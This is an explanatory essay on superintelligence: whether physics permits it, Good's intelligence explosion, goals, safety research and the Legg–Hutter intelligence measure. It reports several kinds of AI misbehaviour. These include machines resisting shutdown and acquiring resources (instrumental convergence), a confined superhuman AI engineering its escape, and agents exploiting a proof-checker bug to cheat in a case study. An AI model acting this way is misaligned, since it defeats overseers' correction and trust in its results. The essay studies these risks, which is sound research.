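# Superintelligence: what the field studies, and whether physics permits machines more intelligent than people

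## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such intellect exists today, but researchers study what one would be like, how it could arise and what it would mean for people. Most of this work concerns machines rather than enhanced humans. It usually starts from the claim that no law of physics prevents matter from computing more than human brains do.

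On 1 May 2014, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Looking beyond the near-term questions of weapons and jobs, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised in ways" that yield "even more advanced computations than the arrangements of particles in human brains". They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of highly intelligent machines.

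That clause is only about computations. It does not include the claims that more advanced computations amount to a greater intellect, that anyone knows how to arrange particles in this way, or that anyone probably will. (A pocket calculator does longer sums than any person can, but people don't consider it intelligent.) The clause compares possible computations only with those of brains, so it cannot support the words just before it, that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". A faster runner may be possible even if running speed has a limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study from the AI company Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view on limits. It holds that physics and the theory of computational complexity would limit even a superintelligence, which would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

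The article's next sentence, on a possible "explosive transition", goes back to Irving Good's 1965 idea that machines of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. This is a separate claim, because the absence of a physical law against such machines is not evidence that they could do this once they existed.

Tegmark has also made a stronger claim, in an interview with The Guardian that MIT News excerpts. He called intelligence "simply a kind of information processing" by moving particles and said that no law of physics stops people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. This claim supplies the missing link between computation and intelligence, but he defines intelligence that way rather than arguing for it. The claim also covers what people can build, but the absence of a law against building such machines does not show that people can build them.

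### The six-step argument

To get from the physics to a reason for doing anything about it, one has to supply what the 2014 clause leaves out. Laid out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. "More intelligent than people" has a clear meaning.
2. Matter other than brains can do what brains do.
3. Brains are far from the physical limits of computing.
4. More computation, rightly organised, gives more intellect.
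5. People can find and build such a machine.
6. This is likely enough, and matters enough, to plan for.

In their sentence on physical law, Hawking and his co-authors assume step 2 and assert only a weak form of step 3. Their claim would be true but uninteresting if the physical limit were one per cent above the human brain. Justifying the word "far" requires calculations about energy, heat and speed. They assume step 2 by saying that other arrangements of particles could perform more advanced computations than those in brains, which takes for granted that brains do their work by computing. Many cognitive scientists hold this theory, but if some part of thinking is not computation, a more powerful computer might not think better.

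A person can accept several steps and reject the next. An engineer might grant the first four and still think that the right organisation is too hard to find. A minister might grant five and judge the prospect too remote to spend money on. Someone who gives each of the first five steps a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the steps before it, should give all five together a chance of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. That is the probability that the argument holds as far as step 5, not the probability that people can build a superintelligence, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. For example, even if brains turned out to be close to the physical limits of computing, a machine with no more computing power than a brain might still outthink people if it had a better program.

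### What "possible" means

The steps do not all use "can" in the same sense, and a good deal of confusion about superintelligence comes from sliding between the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot or could not be so, each true for a different reason. It also contains a small dialogue in which Caesar says that he could have left the palace, the doors being unlocked, and Cleopatra replies that he could not, since he had promised to meet her there. Both are right. For the present argument four senses matter:

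| Sense | A thing is impossible in this sense if | Example of something impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | its description contradicts itself | a married bachelor |
| Physical | it conflicts with the laws of nature | travel faster than light |
| Technical | nobody has the means to make or do it yet | a flight from London to New York in under an hour |
| Practical | an obstacle in the situation at hand prevents it | leaving a palace whose doors are locked |

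Each sense is stricter than the one above it. Whatever a person can do in practice is technically possible, whatever is technically possible is physically possible, and so on up the list, but the reverse does not follow. Steps 2 and 3 concern physical possibility. Step 5 concerns technical possibility, including means that people do not have yet. It also concerns practical possibility for anyone about to spend money on such a machine.

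The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* calls a statement physically possible, relative to a set of laws, if and only if it is logically consistent with those laws. In this sense, it is physically possible for a train to travel at 150 miles per hour, whether or not anyone could lay the track or would want to.

Something may never happen even though no law of nature forbids it. Philosophers illustrate this with two statements that are both true, as far as anyone knows: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and so are all uranium spheres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains that only the statement about uranium has a claim to be a law. Uranium has a critical mass, the quantity at which a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going, and a sphere would pass it and blow itself apart long before it was a mile across. (The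 example requires enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that sustains the reaction.) No law prevents a mile-wide gold sphere, although it would weigh about 42 billion tonnes, vastly more gold than people have ever mined, and in all likelihood nobody will ever make one.

No machine today exceeds people in virtually every domain. This could be true only because nobody has built one, as with the gold spheres, or because physics forbids it, as with the uranium spheres. The 2014 article in effect takes the first position, and the first half of the six-step argument is an attempt to show that this position is right. But if a superintelligent machine is like the gold sphere, it follows only that the machine is physically possible, which is compatible with any probability of its being built, including zero.

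It is also hard to know which sphere is the right comparison. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that there *is* no such law, but the evidence directly supports only the claim that physicists know of none. That is a claim about epistemic possibility. Something is epistemically possible for a person if that person's evidence, together with perfect reasoning, does not rule it out. Genewein and colleagues use this sense when they write that continued acceleration in AI "cannot be ruled out". Epistemic possibility is weaker than physical possibility. Before the discovery of nuclear fission, a chemist would have found nothing in the known laws against a mile-wide sphere of enriched uranium, and would have classed it with the gold sphere as possible. So the absence of a known prohibition should not carry much weight by itself. Better evidence comes from things that exist, because whatever is actual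 is possible, and from using well-tested physics to work out where the limits lie. Human brains show that computation at the human level is possible, but above that level the case depends on those calculations.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a true generalisation a law of nature. David Lewis held that a generalisation is a law if it belongs to the true systems that best balance simplicity and strength, while Bas van Fraassen thinks that there are no laws of nature. The dispute makes little difference here, because someone who agrees with van Fraassen can read "consistent with the laws of nature" as "consistent with the best physical theories" and go through the same six steps.

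### Computation and its measure

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a clerk could carry out without using judgement. Computation, at least in the digital form that concerns most of the argument, means carrying out an algorithm on symbols. In the 1930s Alan Turing made this idea precise with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* describes it as a head that moves along a tape divided into squares, each with a 0 or a 1 on it. At every step the head erases the symbol it finds, prints a 0 or a 1, moves to a neighbouring square and goes into a new state. A fixed table of instructions determines all of this from the current state and the symbol it found.

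This simple device appears able to compute everything that any algorithm can. Turing also showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can do whatever any other Turing machine does if given a coded description of it. Modern computers are universal in this sense, within the limits of their time and memory. If the work of a brain is algorithmic, then an old laptop with unlimited memory and time could do the same work. A machine superior to the brain would therefore not need "more advanced computations" in the sense of computing things that other computers cannot compute in principle. Its advantage would lie in its speed, memory and program. Most functions on the whole numbers have no Turing machine that can compute them, because there are uncountably many such functions and only countably many Turing machines.

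It is harder to say when a physical system is computing. On the simplest account, it computes if its successive states can stand for the successive states of a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* applies this account to a rock warming in the sun. The rock warms by one degree, then another, then a third. If the first and third temperatures stand for 0 and the second and fourth for 1, the rock has computed the sequence 0101, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. If that counts, nearly everything computes, and the claim that particles can be arranged to compute is trivial. Stricter accounts add conditions, for instance that each state of the system must cause the next. The rock fails that test because the sun causes each rise in temperature. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of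 Computation*, a review of a recent book-length attempt at such an account, grants that the distinction between a laptop or a brain and a rock is intuitive, but finds it harder to justify than one might expect. It is clearer that a river does not compute just because a program can model it.

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes one operation as an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. Its examples from that time are a chip that cost about $10,000 and ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost around $1 billion and ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

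Carlsmith notes that speed is only one dimension of computing power. A fast processor sits idle if the machine cannot store the data or move it quickly enough. He gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A machine with enough speed and memory also needs the right software, which Carlsmith acknowledges may be very hard to create. Comparing brains and machines in FLOP/s bears on step 3 but not on steps 4 and 5.

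### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, as Genewein and colleagues use the term. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires an AGI to be able to learn and carry out nearly every intellectual task that humans can, which may be much more than the median person can do. Its definition of superintelligence also includes the potential to set its own goals, a condition absent from the definitions given by Bostrom and by Genewein and colleagues.

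All of these definitions require breadth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman in one domain each, and Genewein and colleagues exclude both by name. There is no agreement on whom a superintelligence has to surpass. In Bostrom's wording, "humans" could mean individuals or whole organisations. Genewein and colleagues choose large organisations. The machine must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. Without a restriction like this, people could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

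They also consider a test that doesn't involve a fixed team. Under this test, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They set it aside, partly because the bar might be much higher. The choice among these definitions affects the later steps. A machine that beat every individual expert in every field, but not the research community of any field, would be a superintelligence if "humans" means individuals, but Genewein and colleagues would place it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. A date or probability estimated under one definition would therefore not apply under the other.

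## What researchers of superintelligence study, and why

In July 2014, the Oxford researchers Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014, *what is superintelligence?*) described to general readers a growing area of research into the nature, origins and consequences of machines more intelligent than people. They quoted the sentence on physical law that Hawking and his co-authors had published eleven weeks earlier. The questions are much older than the field. For about fifty years, a few mathematicians raised them in a radio talk or a single paper and then went back to other work.

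### Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing raised the subject on BBC radio in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Turing thought that people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the radio discussion programme The '51 Society, in which he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

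Irving Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how machines might get so far ahead. The passage that everyone quotes is a small part of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The chapter on such machines and their value takes up about four of some fifty pages, and most of the rest concerns how brains store memories and meanings, which Good thought that designers would have to understand better. His argument runs as follows:

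- (a) An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
- (b) Designing machines is one of these activities.
- (c) So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
- (d) Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
- (e) So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

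Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument depends on (d), though he did not state it.

The definition in (a) compares the machine with any one person, but people design computers in large teams, so a machine that beat every engineer might still do worse than the industry that built it. If it beat the industry too, it could presumably improve on its own design, since people produced that design. But a machine would design its successor, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the successor could improve on itself. Even if every machine does design a better one, the gains may shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on for ever, no machine in the series will be more than about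 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly and generations that don't take ever longer. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

Later writers also start the process with a less capable machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Good's reasoning does not cover the start of this process, because a human-level machine is no better at design than the people who made it. Writers usually fill this gap by pointing out that software is easy to copy. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost of each additional copy, excluding hardware, at close to zero, so one artificial engineer could soon become many.

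### From Solomonoff's equations to a company report

Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into mathematics. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. He then wrote two equations:

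dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first, the community grows with the money spent and with what the money buys. In the second, the price of computing falls faster the more researchers there are. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, so that human researchers alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth of *c* depends on the square of *c*, *c* becomes infinite within a finite time for any positive amount of spending. With R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community every year at constant prices, this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with R = 1.

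Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations break down somewhere before that point. He settled on a growth factor of at least 100 within about 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. He worried about the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, which rested on "faith" beyond the next few technologies. His second equation also assumes that ten times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast, however much they have already discovered. Genewein and colleagues observe that frictions in finite natural systems usually slow this kind of growth long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what level of machine intelligence growth would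 start to slow.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name, the Singularity, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, credited Good with the essence of the idea but thought that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. Good, by contrast, had opened his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Both men believed in the same runaway process, so the explosion argument alone is not enough to decide whether to be hopeful or afraid. That depends on what the machines would do, and this question came to dominate the field.

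Nick Bostrom began by studying whether superintelligence was feasible. Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Under this definition, it could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The published version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on how much processing power a brain has and when hardware would match it. Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis took a theoretical approach, using a formal measure of intelligence and an ideal agent, AIXI, that maximises it. Much of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, concerns how to control such a machine. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book as clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything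 before it.

Legg later co-founded DeepMind. He and his former supervisor, Marcus Hutter, co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and others. Google DeepMind published the paper in June 2026 and later revised it. It closes with a research agenda in seven parts. Six are mainly about how capable AI systems could become and how to measure and predict this, and the seventh is about safety and society. For this study, Genewein and colleagues set aside the safety problem, which fills much of Bostrom's book, by assuming that researchers will solve it well enough. They warn that this is not "a light assumption".

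### Forms, origins and speed

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. For example, a whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer model of a particular brain) running at 10,000 times the speed of the original would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. An example would be a company staffed by millions of copies of a human-level AI. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Humans differ from other animals in a similar way, since a chimpanzee couldn't follow a mathematical proof even if it had more time.

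Vinge had already distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, calling them weak and strong superhumanity, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. If not, speed cannot always substitute for quality. Bostrom answers that any of the forms could in time build the others. That may be true of a fast human mind, which can do research, but it isn't true of a fast dog's mind, so the claim depends on what kind of mind is sped up.

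Writers have proposed several ways superintelligence could arise, including larger AI models, brain emulation, networks of people and computers, and changes to human biology. The 2014 explainer considers another, repeating evolution inside a computer. Following Bostrom, Snyder-Beattie and Dewey suppose that there are about 10²⁵ neurons on Earth, that this population has been evolving for a billion years, and that modelling a neuron takes up to about a million calculations per second. To simulate all of this in one year, a computer would have to perform about 10⁴⁰ calculations per second. (They give 10³⁹ because they rounded down along the way.) This is more than 10²² times the speed of Fugaku, the supercomputer mentioned earlier. They argue that evolution is wasteful for this purpose because it did not select only for intelligence, so researchers might find many shortcuts, though they admit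 it is unclear how much these would save.

Researchers study how fast superintelligence would arrive because people can correct mistakes during a slow change. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that reaching the human level seems much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last stage may be fast. Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that progress will either stop before the human level or continue fairly smoothly past it, unless AI systems greatly accelerate AI research, which is the case Solomonoff's equations describe.

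### Goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

The main objection is that intelligence includes understanding what is worth doing, so a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, as it would discover truths of physics, and act on them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have that skill, and even know which acts are wrong, without being moved by that knowledge. People who deny this must hold that moral knowledge necessarily motivates whoever has it, which is disputed even for human beings. I think the reply succeeds, and that intelligence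 alone therefore doesn't guarantee good goals. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't establish how likely a machine trained on human writing, by people who want it to behave well, would be to end up with alien goals.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives one argument that the danger is practical. AI developers have traditionally designed systems to pursue a fixed, known objective. Outside games and textbook problems, he argues, it is very hard to write down an objective completely and correctly, and a capable system will pursue the faulty version. He proposes instead building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

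Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. Genewein and colleagues trace it to papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012). A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to cure diseases would both achieve more with more computers, and neither could continue its work if it were switched off. Both therefore have a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, even without any hostility to people and although nobody gave them either aim.

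Critics object that this reasoning applies only to systems that pursue goals in the world over long periods. They say an "oracle" that only answers questions would have no use for more computers or for staying switched on. Genewein and colleagues reply that an oracle talking to a world that remembers its answers is still an agent, whose actions are pieces of text. Even if its only goal is to make fewer errors in future predictions, it has an incentive to steer users towards questions with predictable answers. That incentive depends on the goal covering future predictions, so a system whose training rewards each answer separately doesn't have it, and they accept that systems with short horizons might avoid some of the problem. A better reply is that the objection doesn't show companies will stick to these safer systems, since human supervision is slow and expensive, which gives them every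 reason to build systems that act for long stretches by themselves.

### Safety and institutions

The oldest proposal for safety is confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could lock up a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of thought, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to freedom. He was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine, because any rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

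Later work tries to change the machine's goals. Researchers on corrigibility look for designs that cooperate when people correct them, or that are at least indifferent to interruption. Genewein and colleagues list such solutions to the shutdown problem and add that most are theoretical and nobody has yet turned them into practical guarantees for the largest models. Other researchers study what models' internal states represent, hoping to check a system's aims without having to trust its answers.

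Vinge also dismissed prohibition, arguing that the advantages of automation are so great that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Researchers now treat prohibition as a question to study. The Google DeepMind agenda includes questions about how a deliberate slowdown could work, for instance through taxes or bans, what would happen to incomes if the economy came to depend on capital instead of labour, and how scientists could still reach agreement when machines produce more papers than anyone can read. There is much less research on these questions than on the machines themselves.

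### Methods without a specimen

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to study superintelligence, which does not exist. The first works down from the theoretical limit of intelligence, of which AIXI is the best-known model. No computer can run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove things about agents of this type. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs. An agent built to maximise reward has reason to use the box to give itself the highest reward and ignore the world, but an agent built to seek knowledge would lose interest once it had learned how the box works. Such results show what behaviour a goal leads to when the agent has unlimited computing power. They don't show how to build a real machine, and Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to make a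 modern engine.

Researchers also extrapolate upward from existing systems. The same study estimates that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, spending on computing power grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which the study rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Nobody knows whether the rate will last or what abilities the added compute would produce, and a superintelligence might be quite unlike an enlarged version of today's models.

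Researchers experiment on current models as stand-ins for stronger ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. The weak model takes the role that people would have if they had to supervise a superhuman system. When OpenAI researchers tried this in 2023, the strong model usually did better than its weak teacher but worse than when it learned from correct answers. In a newer case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues recount, AI agents in a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. When the work became difficult, one agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents then denounced the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues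 think they could have contained the cheating if the objectors had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters.

This is evidence that groups of agents will exploit a faulty test, and that other agents may help expose it. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a system that understood the experiment better than the experimenters did might cheat without any other agent noticing.

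Forecasting has the longest record of the four methods:

| Forecast | What it expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Good in 1959, in a record kept by Open Philanthropy | a really useful artificial brain | about 1972 to 1989 |
| Good in 1965, as Vinge quotes him | an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | by the end of the century |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | a machine community worth 100 times the human one | about 2036, going by hardware costs |
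| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superhuman AI | by about 2033 |

Good's two forecasts failed, and the deadlines for the other three have not yet passed. Vinge knew of the complaint that enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he named specific dates to avoid being accused of moving the deadline. His claim is therefore testable, but if only one forecast can be checked each decade, finding out whether a method works will take a long time.

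### Who does the work

In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors excepted a few non-profit institutes from their complaint. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and where Snyder-Beattie worked. Oxford closed it in 2024. Another was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

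Much of the work has since moved to the companies that build the largest models, and several of them now name superintelligence as their goal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Later that year Meta gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team. Universities, independent testers such as METR and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also study the models, mostly with whatever access the companies allow. The companies can therefore examine more of the evidence than anyone else, although they also have the largest financial stake in the findings.

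### The case for the field

People who work on superintelligence mostly share a short argument for doing so, which begins with the claim that there is no reason to think human intelligence is the upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey point out that evolution selected brains for reproductive success and not for intelligence alone, and that the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, while data centres have no such limit. They consider it a failure of imagination to picture robots that reach the level of a gifted mathematician and then stop improving. Genewein and colleagues argue that progress would halt at exactly that level only if several separate obstacles all proved insurmountable.

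On this view, the effects would be very large. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, argues that people owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains, which produced every invention and theory, and that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, a greater intellect would speed up almost everything else. But intelligence does not bring good goals with it, for the reasons given above, so nobody can count on this faster development to go well.

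Lastly, preparation takes a long time. Solomonoff thought that people had used nuclear energy badly despite having many years to consider it, and he expected them to have much less time with intelligent machines. Engineers have still not met Good's condition that the machine be docile, more than sixty years after he wrote it. Researchers who make this argument say that if the problem might take decades to solve and the machines might arrive sooner, work should begin before anyone knows when they will arrive.

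### The missing object

Nobody has examined a superintelligence, so a natural objection to the field is that it has nothing to observe. A researcher who is wrong about superintelligence may not find out for decades.

Scientists can study something that does not yet exist. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much pure uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need, before anyone had assembled such a mass. They correctly concluded that a bomb was possible but estimated about 600 grams, when a bare sphere needs around 50 kilograms, more than eighty times as much. They did even this well only because they had equations for how neutrons multiply and some rough laboratory measurements to put into them. Researchers of superintelligence have no equation for predicting a much stronger model's goals from measurements of today's models. For abilities, the closest equivalent is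 scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. These have often predicted well for larger models of the same family, though Genewein and colleagues cite cases where they failed.

The complaint that no superintelligence exists to study applies to some of this work more than the rest. A theorem about ideal agents can be proved without one, and ordinary experiments can test whether agents will exploit a broken proof checker. The complaint is strongest against claims about how fast an intelligence explosion would be or what a superintelligence would want, which are also the claims that make the subject seem urgent.

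Even if someone built a superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would recognise it from everyday tasks, because it would just do them well. Their own standard, a ten-year contest against a huge team of experts, is useless as a practical test. They suggest measuring such systems against each other instead, as people already do with chess engines that no human can beat.

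## Whether intelligence can be measured beyond the human level

Chess engines can have higher ratings than any human player because each game has an undisputed result, but thinking in general has no such result. Step 1 of the six-step argument is that "more intelligent than people" has a clear meaning. This requires either a measure that works for minds of any kind or a way to compare minds without one.

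IQ does not measure intelligence beyond the human level. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a normal 12-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. A score therefore measures how rare a performance is among people. On that curve, about one person in eight billion would reach 195, so a much higher score would not correspond to anyone alive. IQ tests also include tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as remembering digits and doing sums.

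### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and extracted what they had in common, which was roughly an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of what the agent has done and seen.
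- μ is an environment, meaning a task together with its surroundings. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer program can describe.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal Turing machine, known as the reference machine.
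- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit one has a weight of about one billionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score. It lies between 0 and 1 because the weights add up to at most 1.

The formula uses rewards because many agents do not understand instructions. Researchers who study rats use food for the same reason. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, as a result, an agent may fail either because it can't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

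The formula doesn't refer to people. A person, a rat and a program each respond to a history with an action, so each has a score, and there is no reason for the human score to be the highest possible. This is the kind of meaning step 1 requires.

The weights are harder to justify. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that a common IQ test, Raven's matrices, also rewards people for finding the simplest pattern in a row of shapes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One good objection to that appeal is that Occam's razor is advice on what to believe, while the weights also determine how much each task counts, and a simple task need not be important.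 Noughts and crosses, for example, would count for more than running a hospital because a much shorter program can describe it.

### AIXI, and why nobody can compute it

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and gives each one an initial weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation relative to those that did not. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the hypotheses. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries something new whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up.

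Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI gets the best weighted average reward across environments, but not the highest reward in every one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that other agents certainly do better on Earth, because they start with knowledge of it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues reply that AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair contest would give it the same training data as its rival. Even then, a specialised system might beat it on a few tests, and AIXI is certain to win only as the range of tests becomes very wide.

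Neither the score nor the agent is computable, because no program can work out K in every case. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could. With a few more lines, which might bring it to 1,200 bits, it could go through all strings of 0s and 1s in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the 1,000-bit program cannot exist. The same argument works for a program of any other length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable". A computer can get closer and closer to it, but there is no point at which its estimate is guaranteed to be close enough.

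This doesn't refute step 1, because a quantity can have an exact value that nobody can work out. Legg and Veness also proposed an approximation for practical tests. A more serious problem is that the value depends on an arbitrary choice.

### The choice of reference machine

There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, just as there are many programming languages, and a task that takes a short program on one may take a longer program on another. The difference is at most the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs, which is a fixed number of bits. The choice of machine hardly matters for an agent that only predicts a computable sequence, because a bad choice adds a limited number of mistakes. But even a 100-bit interpreter can change a task's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

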